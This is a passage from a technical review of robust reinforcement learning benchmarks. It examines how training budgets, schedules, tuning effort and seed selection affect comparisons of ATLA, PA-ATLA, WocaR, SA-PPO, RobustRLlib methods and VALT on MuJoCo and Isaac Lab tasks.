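| HalfCheetah | 5,058 | 4,872 | 3,493 | 3,329 |
| Walker2d | 3,663 | 3,450 | 2,170 | 2,332 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 3,694 | 2,208 | 2,685 |

Under the SA-RL attack, ATLA is ahead of PA-ATLA on all four tasks with full training. This is unsurprising, since ATLA trains against an SA-RL adversary and PA-ATLA does not. After the cut, ATLA stays ahead on Hopper and HalfCheetah but falls behind on Walker2d and Ant. Under the PA-AD attack, PA-ATLA leads on all four tasks at both budgets.

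*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* attributes PA-ATLA's advantage in short runs to its adversary, which learns faster than ATLA's. A better adversary early in training gives the agent more useful practice. The result on Ant fits this explanation well, because ATLA's adversary has to shift 111 observation values there and takes longest to learn. But Walker2d and HalfCheetah both have 17 observation values, and the order changed on only one of them, so the number of values can't be the whole explanation.

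The later tables in Liang and colleagues' paper show the same pattern on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. On HalfCheetah, they show PA-ATLA ahead by 30 points after the training budget is cut.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* averages scores over five attacks for full-budget training, but over only the three strongest (RS, SA-RL and PA-AD) for shorter training. Over those three attacks, ATLA's average on Hopper falls from 1,749 to 999, or by 43 percent, when training is shortened. Comparing the averages in the two tables, 2,245 and 999, would overstate the drop as 56 percent.

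The test also leaves out SA-PPO, which already has results at 2 million steps on the smaller tasks. Adding it changes the picture, again using the average over the three attacks:

| Task | SA-PPO, 2 million | ATLA, 5 million | ATLA, 2 million | PA-ATLA, 5 million | PA-ATLA, 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,021 | 1,749 | 999 | 2,351 | 1,288 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,941 | 4,147 | 2,710 | 4,646 | 3,004 |
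| Walker2d | 2,586 | 2,709 | 1,697 | 3,221 | 2,051 |

At full budgets, SA-PPO ranks last on all three tasks, but at 2 million steps it beats ATLA on all three and PA-ATLA on Walker2d. Its lead over ATLA is less certain on Hopper and HalfCheetah, because later 2-million-step ATLA runs by Liang and colleagues average 1,592 and 3,353 on those tasks, above SA-PPO's scores. On Walker2d, their ATLA run averages 2,025, so SA-PPO beats ATLA in either set of runs, and its rise on that task is the best-supported reversal in the two papers.

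Standard PPO also does better against ATLA in this comparison than in the later one. On Walker2d under PA-AD, the strongest attack, the 2-million-step ATLA policy in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* scores 516, below the 804 that PPO reaches with the same number of steps. The later ATLA run scores 1,544, well above PPO.

### How reliable are the reversals?

Two medium-performing ATLA policies, trained with the same number of steps by the same group, differ by 1,028 points. The same comparison gives 477 and 1,135 on Hopper and 856 and 1,856 on HalfCheetah. Many of the reversals above are much smaller than these differences.

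The published "±" figures are standard deviations over 50 test episodes of one trained policy. They measure how much that policy's return varies between episodes, but not how much the result would change with a different training seed.

For two policies with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference between their average returns over 50 episodes is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{50}}.$$

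In the earlier test on Walker2d, PA-ATLA's lead after the cut is 162 points, with a standard error of about 149, so it is uncertain which of the two policies is better. On Ant, the lead is 477 points, with a standard error of about 10, which leaves little doubt that PA-ATLA's policy is better under that attack. This does not show that PA-ATLA usually produces better policies than ATLA after 5 million steps, because there is only one policy from each method.

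*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports the medium performer of 21 trained policies, and Liang and colleagues report a medium performer out of 30. This is much better than picking the best run, but the tables leave out the spread across policies, which a reader would need to judge a difference of a few hundred points. Liang and colleagues also give learning curves that show variation over 20 seeds, and they describe WocaR as converging much faster than the other methods. Those curves are better evidence for WocaR's speed than the table of shorter runs.

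Some scores are also lower after longer training. On Walker2d under PA-AD, ATLA scores 1,544 after 2 million steps and 1,224 after 5 million. Ordinary variation between runs seems the most likely explanation, since the earlier 2-million-step run scored 516. But ATLA may also gradually overfit to its own SA-RL adversary and become easier for a different attacker to exploit, or the search for attackers may have done less well against the shorter run. Similarly, PA-ATLA on Ant scores 2,403 under PA-AD after 5 million steps in the earlier paper and 1,765 after 7.5 million in the later one.

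The full and shortened runs may also come from different experiments. Liang and colleagues say they reproduced ATLA and PA-ATLA, but their full-budget averages for ATLA without an attack and under random noise, MAD, RS and SA-RL are identical on all four tasks to those Zhang and colleagues had published. Although the shortened results are new, these full-budget averages probably come from the earlier paper, because retraining would almost never give the same numbers to the last digit.

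Comparing the two tables may therefore mean comparing one group's full run with another group's short run, which could differ in code or tuning as well as budget. Even a small difference in code or tuning could lower the short run's score and look like the effect of less training. Some standard deviations also differ where the averages are identical. For SA-PPO on Walker2d under SA-RL, for example, Zhang and colleagues give 1,136 and Liang and colleagues give 336, so any calculation based on these deviations is rough.

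The tuning probably favors WocaR in the shorter comparison. Liang and colleagues developed WocaR and chose its settings by a grid search at the budget it uses in both tables. They describe how the other methods were tuned but do not mention retuning them for fewer steps. A learning rate that works well over 5 million steps may be too low for 2 million.

There is also no table in which all three methods train for 5 million steps. The full-budget table compares ATLA after 5 million steps with WocaR and SA-PPO after 2 million. If all three had 5 million, WocaR's lead might be larger than in either table. SA-PPO might also move up, since its last place at full budgets comes from comparing its short run with longer ones. Zhang and colleagues found that extra training did not help standard PPO against strong attacks, but they do not report the same check for SA-PPO.

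Despite these problems, the drop in ATLA's return on Ant is hard to dismiss, because the two shortened runs score 2,045 and 2,208 under SA-RL, both far below the full run's 3,765. The exact size of WocaR's 1,777-point lead is uncertain, but ATLA very probably needs more than 7.5 million counted steps to come close to WocaR on Ant.

### Stopping a long run or planning a short one

Experimenters can cut a method's usual 5 million training steps to 2 million in two ways. They can stop the usual run at 2 million steps (a truncated run) or compress every schedule to fit 2 million steps before training starts (a rescheduled run). The two can produce quite different policies.

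The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's weights, is one reason. PPO programs often lower it steadily to zero over the planned length of the run:

$$\alpha(n)=\alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n}{N_{\text{plan}}}\right).$$

Here α₀ is the initial learning rate, n is the number of steps so far and N_plan is the planned total. If the plan is 5 million steps, the learning rate after 2 million is still 60 percent of its initial value. The policy is still changing a lot from one update to the next, and the experimenters may stop just after a bad update. If the plan is 2 million steps, the learning rate has reached zero by then and the policy has settled.

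Robust methods often also schedule the size of the disturbances. Suppose a method for Walker2d raises the disturbance limit ε evenly from 0 to 0.05 over a 5-million-step run. If the experimenters stop the run at 2 million steps, the policy has trained only on disturbances up to 0.02. Testing it at 0.05 then exposes it to disturbances two and a half times as large as any in training. If they instead shorten the schedule to fit 2 million steps, training reaches 0.05 by the end but spends less time at each size.

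Stopping a run early can therefore make a robust method look worse than it would if the run had been planned for the smaller budget. Standard PPO loses less from an early stop because it has no disturbance schedule. Methods whose normal runs are already short also lose less. WocaR gradually increases both the disturbance size and the weight on its worst-case estimate, and on the three smaller tasks the weight rises from 0 to 0.8. Both increases finish within its 2-million-step run. If a longer linear schedule were stopped 40 percent of the way through, the weight would have reached only 0.32.

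Neither paper states which kind of short run it used. Liang and colleagues say only that the methods had the same number of training steps, and *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* gives step counts without mentioning schedules. If they truncated the runs, WocaR was the only method in the later comparison that completed its planned training, except that SA-PPO and PPO also did so on the smaller tasks.

There is some indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested ATLA at five points during training, and 40 percent of a 5-million-step run is 2 million steps. That gives a real truncated run to compare with the two sets of short runs, using the return under the RS attack:

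| Task | Long run, at 2 million steps | Short run, Liang and colleagues | Short run, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* | Long run, at 5 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 631 | 2,098 | 1,349 | 2,244 |
| Walker2d | 1,744 | 2,439 | 2,405 | 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,986 | 4,074 | 3,781 | 4,806 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, both short runs do clearly better than the long run had by the same point, as one would expect if the researchers had rescheduled the short runs. On HalfCheetah the three scores are close, but the published score at 2 million steps is identical to the one at 1 million, including the standard deviation, so it may be a copying error.

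The evidence for rescheduling is still weak, because a single point in a training run can be misleading. On Hopper, the long run's natural return was 3,440 after 1 million steps, 1,161 after 2 million and 3,013 after 3 million, so 2 million was an unusually bad point to stop.

A rescheduled run is suited to testing what each method can do with a budget known in advance, such as 2 million steps. A truncated run is suited to testing how well each method performs if a longer job has to stop early. Truncation takes less compute, because one long run provides results at many budgets, but those results can be erratic. On Walker2d, the ATLA run of Zhang and colleagues scored 1,744 under RS after 2 million steps, 739 after 3 million and 2,550 after 4 million. Standard PPO scores 1,336 under the same attack, so this ATLA run would beat PPO if stopped at 2 million or 4 million steps but lose to it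 at 3 million.

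## What budgets do current benchmarks give each method?

A benchmark that compares methods from many research groups can use native budgets, which are the training lengths in the original papers or released configurations, or it can give every method the same budget. Chen and colleagues mostly use native budgets in RobustRLlib. Their library covers 17 robust methods, while none of the six related benchmarks and libraries they list evaluates more than four.

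### The main comparison in RobustRLlib

The main comparison has 20 methods, six standard and 14 robust. Eight learn online, by acting in a simulator, and 12 learn offline. Chen and colleagues trained each method with five seeds, froze the policies and ran 20 episodes in every disturbed setting.

There are 220 of these settings, half for the online methods and half for the offline ones. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the settings change gravity, the robot's morphology or the strength of its motors, by 10 percent at the mildest level and 40 percent at the most severe. Other tasks include mazes, driving and landing a spacecraft, with changes such as more friction or stronger wind. Some settings disturb the agent's actions, but none of the 220 disturbs its observations. Chen and colleagues test disturbed observations in a separate set of 44 settings, all on Hopper.

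To combine tasks, they convert each average return R̄ into a score:

$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}.$$

On the three walking tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. On Hopper, those scores correspond to returns of about −20 and 3,234, so one point equals about 33 units of return.

The robust methods score 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe. Both groups do worse as the disturbances grow. Part of the larger lead at the mildest level may come from DR-SAC (SAC with domain randomization). On the walking tasks, DR-SAC trains with the same three quantities varying by up to 10 percent, so the mildest test settings lie at the edge of its training range.

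The lead also depends on which standard algorithms the robust methods build on. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate two gains for each family of methods, one comparing a method with its own base algorithm and the other comparing the whole family with the average of all six standard methods.

| Family | Gain over own base (95% interval) | Gain over all standard methods | Methods with a matched base |
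|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 | 3 |
| Online, changed environment | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 | 2 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 | 1 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 | 1 |
| Offline, generated futures | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 | 3 |

The last family's gain depends heavily on the baseline. Its three methods train a network to generate plausible future states and learn from those states as well as from the data. They beat the average of the standard methods by 9.8 points, but all three build on IQL, a strong standard method for offline learning. They beat IQL itself by only 2.5 points, and the interval for that difference includes zero.

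### Which methods trained longer?

The online budgets depend mainly on the base algorithm, while the offline budgets are mostly the same:

| Methods | Training budget |
|---|---|
| SAC, DR-SAC, RSC-SAC | 1 million steps |
| PPO, RARL-PPO, RARL-TRPO | 2 million steps |
| ATLA, ATLA-SA | about 5 million steps |
| Nine of the 12 offline methods | 1 million updates |
| RAMBO | 2 million updates on the walking and door tasks, 1 million elsewhere |
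| RORL | 3 million updates on the walking and door tasks, 1 million elsewhere |
| RFQI | 500,000 updates on larger batches |

Chen and colleagues call ATLA-SA-PPO their strongest online method and RORL their strongest offline one. ATLA-SA-PPO adds the SA penalty and an LSTM to ATLA's alternating training. It trained for 2.5 times as many steps as PPO. RORL trains a policy and value estimates that change little when the recorded states change slightly. On the walking tasks, it made three times as many updates as the standard offline methods.

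The difference in computation is larger than these ratios suggest. RORL updates ten action-value networks per training step, while IQL updates two, plus one other value network. Over a full run on Hopper, that comes to 30 million network updates for RORL and 3 million for IQL. The offline budgets also count only policy and value network updates, so they exclude training an environment model, which RAMBO and the methods that generate futures all need.

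In the separate tests on Hopper, DR-SAC did best against changed dynamics and delays, and ATLA-SA-PPO did best against disturbed observations and actions. DR-SAC trained for only 1 million steps, the same as plain SAC, so longer training does not explain both results. In the main comparison, the online family that changes the environment gained 6.6 points over its base algorithms, while the family that includes both ATLA methods gained 5.5. The 6.6-point gain apparently comes from DR-SAC and RARL-PPO, each with the same listed budget as its base. A gain of this size therefore does not require a longer run, though longer training may still have helped ATLA.

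Chen and colleagues leave RORL and RAMBO out of the column of offline gains over a matched base, because neither method has a matched base in the library. The two methods' longer budgets can therefore affect only the column that compares each family with all six standard methods.

On Hopper, even the two strongest methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores when Chen and colleagues applied several disturbances at once. The researchers combined changes in friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, noisy actions and delays, using a humanoid robot project as a guide.

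Budgets also complicate the comparison of on-policy and off-policy methods. The off-policy methods generally scored higher on the walking tasks, although they had at most half as many steps. The on-policy methods did better in the maze and in driving. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because recent experience is more useful there, but the on-policy methods had two to five times as many steps, which could account for part of their lead.

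A method may also use much of its budget before the part that makes it robust starts. RSC-SAC, for example, rewrites stored experience so that the policy relies less on misleading correlations. Its settings for the driving task include a warm-up of 400,000 steps. If the rewriting starts after the warm-up, it affects 60 percent of the run.

### What the timings cover

Chen and colleagues defend giving PPO more steps than SAC with timings on Walker2d, averaged over three seeds on H100 GPUs. PPO took 0.80 hours for 2 million steps, and SAC took 1.60 hours for 1 million. At that rate, PPO could have completed about 4 million steps in the time SAC took.

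PPO's training times varied much more between seeds than SAC's, with a standard deviation of 0.29 hours compared with 0.03. Still, the timings support the narrow claim that training PPO for 2 million steps takes no longer than training SAC.

The timing table has no entry for ATLA, but PPO's speed gives a rough minimum. At that speed, 5 million steps would take 2.0 hours. Chen and colleagues describe ATLA's 5 million steps as those of the protagonist (the agent). If the adversary collects as many again, the simulator runs for 10 million steps and training takes about 4.0 hours. The real time is probably longer, because ATLA runs two policies at every step and ATLA-SA also trains an LSTM.

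Either estimate exceeds the time for both PPO and SAC, so the argument about elapsed time does not extend to ATLA.

Chen and colleagues describe the 5 million as the agent's steps, which supports the reading that each ATLA iteration includes a batch for the agent and another for the adversary. However, they may have taken the description from the configuration without counting calls to the simulator.

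### The missing control

They defend ATLA's budget by saying that they left its official configuration unchanged. The released configurations give PPO 976 iterations and ATLA 2,441, of 2,048 steps each, so the benchmark compares the two methods at the same budgets as the original results. Keeping each method's original budget also reduces the risk of undertraining a slow one. Shorter runs by Liang and colleagues suggest that ATLA can lose much of its return when its training is cut to 2 million steps.

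However, if ATLA beats PPO when the original pairing is repeated, the difference could come from the adversary, the additional training or both. The missing control is PPO trained for 5 million steps. At the measured speed, one such run on Walker2d would take about 2 hours, and five seeds would take about 10 hours on one H100, which is short compared with the rest of the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues found that longer training does not help PPO against strong attacks, but they tested disturbed observations. The 220 settings in RobustRLlib mostly change the physics instead, and a PPO policy that has learned a steadier walk with longer training might cope better with a heavier leg or weaker motors. Chen and colleagues justify giving PPO 2 million steps by showing that it still makes meaningful progress after the first million, which is also a reason to check whether it improves after the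 second.

Training PPO for 5 million steps would give its agent as much experience as ATLA's agent gets. Matching ATLA's total simulator use would take PPO about 10 million steps, if ATLA's adversary collects as much data as its agent.

For RORL, the most direct test would be to run it for 1 million updates on the walking tasks and compare the result with that from its usual 3 million. Training IQL for 3 million updates would also help, but IQL and RORL differ in much more than robustness.

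### Equal interactions in Isaac Lab

For two tasks in Isaac Lab, a simulator that runs many robots in parallel on a graphics processor, Chen and colleagues used a common budget instead. In one task, the Unitree G1 humanoid has to walk, and in the other, a Franka robot arm has to open a drawer. All five methods build on PPO:

| Method | Walking humanoid | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, DR-PPO, RAMU-PPO | 1,500 × 4,096 × 24 | 3,200 × 512 × 96 |
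| ATLA-PPO | 750 × 2 × 4,096 × 24 | 1,600 × 2 × 512 × 96 |
| SPiDR-PPO | 900 × 512 × 320 | 3,200 × 512 × 96 |
| Total interactions for every method | 147,456,000 | 157,286,400 |

Each product is iterations × parallel environments × steps per environment. ATLA's extra factor of two accounts for the adversary's phase.

RAMU and SPiDR are robust safe methods, which train a policy to earn a high return while keeping a separate cost below a threshold. Here, a robot incurs cost by moving its joints too close to their limits. RAMU accounts for unfavorable changes in the next state. SPiDR trains with randomized physics and penalizes situations where predictions of the next state disagree.

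Chen and colleagues trained three seeds of each method and tested them for 128 episodes per condition. On the drawer task, DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO both opened the drawer in 99.6 percent of episodes. SPiDR-PPO stayed within the cost limit in 84 percent of episodes, but DR-PPO never did. On the humanoid task, the two policies with the highest performance scores survived only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed actions. SPiDR-PPO had the highest return and survival rate under those delays. Chen and colleagues conclude that only the robust safe methods, especially SPiDR, combined high performance with safety on both tasks.

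These results are easier to interpret than the main comparison because no method had a larger counted budget. The difference on the drawer task probably comes from the objectives, since DR-PPO does not try to limit the cost. But PPO and RAMU-PPO trained on the normal task, while the other three methods trained with randomized physics, so any lead they have over plain PPO may be partly due to the randomization.

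The count also covers only what Chen and colleagues call "retained primary training interactions". SPiDR uses eight auxiliary members per environment to measure disagreement about the next state, and the products above do not include them. These members seem to add computation outside the matched total, whether they run the simulator or a learned model.

### Five million steps for every method

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) trained each of five methods for 5 million steps with ten seeds in *RRLS*, a benchmark for robustness to changes in physics. The methods were plain TD3, domain randomization, RARL, NR-MDP (in which an adversary controls part of each action) and M2TD3 (in which an adversary chooses the physical parameters). All five build on TD3, an off-policy algorithm similar to SAC, and use the same network architecture.

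They varied three quantities in each environment, such as floor friction, torso mass and thigh mass on Hopper. The scores below are scaled so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1, then averaged over five environments:

| Method | Worst physics | Average over all physics |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

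M2TD3 scores highest in the worst physics and domain randomization scores highest on average, so each method leads on the measure it is designed to maximise. But some results varied a lot. On HumanoidStandup, for example, M2TD3's worst-physics score of 1 has a standard deviation of 3.32, so the ranking of methods on that task is uncertain.

Every method trains for 5 million steps, so training length can't explain why M2TD3 beats TD3. But the size of that shared budget does affect the ranking. On Walker, TD3 and domain randomization learned quickly at first, while the adversarial methods started more slowly. M2TD3 had the highest return by 5 million steps, and RARL settled only towards the end. So a shared budget of 2 million steps would probably have favored TD3 and domain randomization, at least in training return.

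Zouitine and colleagues say they measured performance after 5 million steps to compare the methods after convergence. RARL's late progress on Walker makes it doubtful that RARL had converged there. If it was still improving, its low score reflects slow learning as well as the quality of the policy it would converge to.

In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024), Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues used the same budget of 5 million steps, again with TD3 and ten seeds. The title refers to a limit on how quickly the physics can change, not on training time. M2TD3's adversary can choose a light torso at one step and a heavy one at the next, which may make the policy too cautious. The time-constrained adversary can change the physical parameters by only 0.001 per step, with each parameter scaled from 0 to 1, so it would need a whole episode of 1,000 steps to move one parameter across its range.

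Because TD3 is off-policy, the agent and the time-constrained adversary can both learn from the same stored steps, which avoids the problem in ATLA of deciding whose steps to count. The adversary still adds computation that the common step count does not include.

TC-M2TD3 adds this limit to M2TD3. To test each trained agent, the researchers trained a new time-constrained adversary against it for 5 million steps, as many as the agent had received. TC-M2TD3 scored 2.90, compared with 1.47 for domain randomization and 1.00 for ordinary M2TD3. When the physics stayed fixed during each episode, TC-M2TD3 scored 1.02 in the worst physics, almost the same as M2TD3. With the same number of training steps, training against the slower adversary therefore greatly improved performance under gradual changes and, on average, didn't reduce it in the worst fixed physics.

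For TD3, domain randomization, M2TD3 and RARL, the scores with fixed physics are identical in the two papers, including the standard deviations. They almost certainly come from the same runs, so the second paper does not independently confirm the ranking in the first.

### Robust training with about a million steps

A common budget is harder to justify when some methods use PPO and others use SAC. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO and SAC methods at very different training lengths. It introduces virtual alternative training (VALT), which makes SAC robust to disturbed observations without training an adversary in the simulator.

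VALT relies on the fact that the agent and the adversary want opposite things. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of its return after taking action a in the true state s. As with WocaR, a false observation ŝ can change which action the agent picks but not what that action does in s. The value of ŝ to the adversary is

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,\hat s)=-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big].$$

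The adversary can use the agent's own estimate to measure how harmful each false observation is, so it does not need to learn a separate estimate from new episodes.

One version, VALT-SOFT, uses an adversary that prefers harmful observations but does not always pick the worst one. It chooses ŝ with probability

$$\nu(\hat s\mid s)\propto p(\hat s\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{V(s,\hat s)}{\alpha}\right).$$

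Here p is the uniform distribution over the ε-box, and V(s, ŝ) is the agent's expected value after seeing ŝ, including SAC's entropy bonus. A small α concentrates the attack on the worst observations, and a large α makes it more like random noise.

Suppose there are three possible observations, with values of 300, 290 and 250, and α is 20. The adversary picks them with probabilities of about 7, 11 and 82 percent. The agent's average value is about 258, compared with 280 under uniform noise and 250 under the worst observation. In practice, VALT-SOFT trains a network to produce these disturbances. The other version, VALT-EPS, mixes uniform noise with the worst observation that a gradient search finds.

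Both versions learn from stored steps, and they need extra computation for the disturbances but no separate simulator steps for an adversary. The gradient search takes so much computation that VALT-EPS uses it only during updates and collects new experience with random noise.

Nakanishi and colleagues also built SAC-PPO, in which a SAC agent trains against a PPO adversary that needs its own simulator steps. The table below gives each method's lowest return across the attacks tested, which differ slightly between the PPO and SAC groups. Training length, in millions of steps, is in brackets. Robust-PPO and Robust-SAC are PPO and SAC with the SA penalty.

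| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −128 (5) | 871 (5) | 540 (5) | −404 (10) |
| Robust-PPO | 2,839 (5) | 1,528 (5) | 281 (5) | 3,196 (10) |
| ATLA-PPO | 3,504 (10) | 1,806 (10) | 2,359 (10) | 2,408 (20) |
| WocaR-PPO | 1,566 (2) | 1,575 (2) | 3,791 (2) | −637 (10) |
| SAC | −51 (1) | 2,979 (0.5) | 337 (1.5) | −1,953 (3) |
| Robust-SAC | 2,026 (1) | 2,947 (0.5) | 5,180 (1.5) | 68 (3) |
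| SAC-PPO | 1,823 (6) | 3,198 (5.5) | 1,343 (6.5) | −354 (13) |
| VALT-EPS | 4,647 (1) | 3,212 (0.5) | 3,442 (1.5) | 1,487 (3) |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 (1) | 2,986 (0.5) | 4,981 (1.5) | 2,757 (3) |

VALT-SOFT beats every PPO-based method on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d with fewer steps, though its lead over ATLA on HalfCheetah is only 80 points. Robust-PPO outperforms it on Ant, but uses more than three times as many steps.

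Some of this advantage comes from SAC rather than VALT. On Hopper, plain SAC scores 2,979 after half a million steps, higher than all the PPO-based methods. Comparing VALT-SOFT with Robust-SAC is more informative, because both use SAC and have the same number of steps. VALT-SOFT does much better than Robust-SAC on HalfCheetah and Ant, about the same on Hopper and slightly worse on Walker2d.

The comparison with SAC-PPO supports the claim that the adversary does not need its own simulator steps. SAC-PPO uses exactly 5 million more steps than SAC on the three smaller tasks and 10 million more on Ant, which suggests most of its steps go to the adversary. VALT-EPS still scores higher than SAC-PPO on all four tasks, though by only 14 points on Hopper. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that SAC-PPO does worse because it is hard to keep the agent and the adversary learning at compatible speeds.

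VALT uses fewer steps than PPO but may not take less time. At the speeds that Chen and colleagues measured on Walker2d, 1.5 million steps of plain SAC would take 2.4 hours and 5 million steps of PPO would take 2.0 hours. VALT would take longer than plain SAC because it also has to calculate its disturbances. The speeds come from different code, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that VALT's advantage is greatest when simulator steps are scarce. ATLA's 10 million steps would take at least 4.0 hours at PPO's speed, so VALT might be faster than ATLA.

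Nakanishi and colleagues use learning curves measured without attacks to discuss how many steps each method needs. Those curves show when a policy has learned the task, but its return under attack may keep rising afterwards. A longer run could therefore change the ranking even if the return without attacks has levelled off.

### ATLA and PPO under three budget rules

Nakanishi and colleagues' results also partly supply the control missing from RobustRLlib. On the smaller tasks, the researchers give PPO 5 million steps and ATLA 10 million, and they attribute the doubling to ATLA's alternating training. If ATLA's steps are split equally between the agent and its adversary, the agent learned from 5 million steps, the same as PPO's. ATLA's lowest return is still higher than PPO's on all four tasks, by 935 points on Hopper and by more than 1,800 on each of the others.

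A difference in training length is therefore unlikely to explain ATLA's advantage against disturbed observations. However, ATLA also includes the SA penalty on every task except Walker2d, so the penalty could account for part of the advantage on those tasks. The comparison also provides little evidence about changes in physics, which make up most of RobustRLlib's main comparison.

ATLA's budget relative to PPO's varies widely between these experiments, even between the two parts of RobustRLlib. The ratios below assume that the 5 million steps in RobustRLlib's main comparison include only the agent's steps, and that the totals in the other two experiments are split equally between the agent and the adversary.

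| Experiment | Agent's steps, ATLA relative to PPO | Simulator steps, ATLA relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRLlib, main comparison | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| RobustRLlib, Isaac Lab | 0.5 times | Equal |
| Nakanishi and colleagues, smaller tasks | Equal | 2 times |

If ATLA wins with 2.5 times the experience, it may have needed the longer run, and if it loses in Isaac Lab, it may have had too little experience to learn the task. The native budget is useful for predicting how good a policy ATLA will produce with its recommended settings. It is much less useful for judging whether adversarial training is worth the extra compute, because PPO is never run with the same resources.

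## What besides training length has to be matched?

Training PPO and ATLA for the same number of steps would not be enough to make their scores comparable. The experimenters may still have tried more settings for one method, tested it at a point in training when it happened to score higher, picked its agent from more runs, or searched less thoroughly for attacks on it. Each of these can add hundreds of points to a method's score without improving the method.

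### Tuning

Standard PPO already has several settings, such as the learning rates of its two networks and the size of its entropy bonus, which rewards random actions to encourage exploration. Robust methods add more. SA-PPO has a penalty weight, κ. The strongest version of ATLA also has κ, plus two learning rates and an entropy bonus for the adversary. WocaR has a weight on its worst-case estimate, and schedules for that weight and for the size of the disturbances.

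Zhang and colleagues reused settings where they could. For PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, they took values that earlier researchers had found by grid search, which tries every combination of a few candidate values. On HalfCheetah and Ant they ran their own grid search over the two learning rates and the entropy bonus. The robust methods then started from PPO's settings:

| Method | Reused from PPO | Searched |
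|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | All settings | κ, between 0.000001 and 1 |
| ATLA | All of the agent's settings except the entropy bonus | The agent's entropy bonus, and the adversary's two learning rates and entropy bonus |

In ATLA with the SA penalty, the published values of κ differ between tasks, so they presumably tuned that too.

Liang and colleagues used published settings for PPO and RADIAL, tried five values of κ for SA-PPO, and searched some of the adversary's settings for PA-ATLA. They do not say how many settings their grid search for WocaR covered. That number matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high.

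Suppose two methods are equally good, and a run of either scores 3,000 on average whatever the settings, with a standard deviation of 400. If the experimenters try k settings once each and report the best score, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of }k]=\mu+c_k\,\sigma,$$

where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation and, for normally distributed scores, c_k has the values below.

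| Settings tried | c_k | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3,465 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3,747 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4,003 |

Trying 20 settings for one method and only one for the other gives the first method an average lead of 747 points from luck alone. The first method also scores higher 95 percent of the time, because it has 20 of the 21 runs and each run is equally likely to score highest. If the experimenters retrained the winning setting with new seeds, its average would fall back to 3,000.

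Training several agents for each setting reduces the bias. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each κ and compared the median agents. In the example above, the median of 21 runs has a standard deviation of only about 110, so the best of 20 medians would be about 3,200. But this takes 420 runs, and some bias remains. Zhang and colleagues chose κ by the worst-case return under all their attacks, and they report that same number for SA-PPO.

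Giving each method the same number of tries is not a fair comparison either, because a method with more settings is harder to tune. If each setting has three candidate values, tuning SA-PPO's κ takes three tries. The five extra settings in ATLA with the SA penalty have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and 20 tries would cover about 8 percent of them. Each ATLA try is also longer, at 5 million steps compared with 2 million for PPO. Matching the total compute spent on tuning is therefore more informative for someone with limited compute. It can leave ATLA worse tuned than PPO, but the comparison should reflect that because it is a real disadvantage of using ATLA.

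A simple check is to vary the rival method's main setting over a wide range. Zhang and colleagues did this for SA-PPO on Hopper, and no value of κ they tried matched ATLA's performance under the strongest attack. At κ = 1, even the natural return was only 1,436, compared with 3,705 for the SA-PPO agent in their main table. Poor tuning of κ is therefore unlikely to explain ATLA's lead on Hopper.

Liang and colleagues varied WocaR's own weight instead. They trained agents with 40 different weights on each of three tasks, plotted ten of them, and concluded that WocaR can always find policies that beat the other robust methods on both natural and worst-attack return. To support that conclusion fully, they would have to vary κ for SA-PPO and the corresponding settings of the other methods just as widely, because a method tried with 40 settings has an advantage over one tried with a single setting.

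When researchers rerun someone else's method, they may tune it less than their own or use a different network. Nakanishi and colleagues retuned the penalty for Robust-PPO and the adversary's settings for PA-ATLA, but they ran WocaR with its published settings and without an LSTM. They gave Robust-PPO an LSTM and think this is why it looks more robust than in earlier papers. Under PA-AD attackers trained with PPO, their WocaR agent scores 896 on Ant, while Liang and colleagues report 3,164. On Walker2d the rerun scores higher than the original, at 4,376 against 2,722. The missing LSTM may explain some of these differences, but the attackers and seeds also differ.

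Nakanishi and colleagues also tuned their own SAC-based methods unevenly, but in a different way. For Robust-SAC, which is SAC with the SA penalty, they searched over six penalty weights from 1 to 300. VALT-SOFT also has a penalty weight, except on Walker2d, where it uses no penalty. It has three more settings: how strongly the adversary concentrates on the worst observations, the share of experience collected under attack, and the interval at which the adversary restarts from scratch. The chosen values of all these settings differ between tasks. Nakanishi and colleagues report that the results are not very sensitive to the adversary's concentration or the restart interval, which makes the uneven tuning less of a concern. They found that the share of experience under attack matters more, especially on Ant.

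### Which checkpoint to test

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. Experimenters can test the final checkpoint, or save several and test the best one. Robust methods may gain more from testing the best one.

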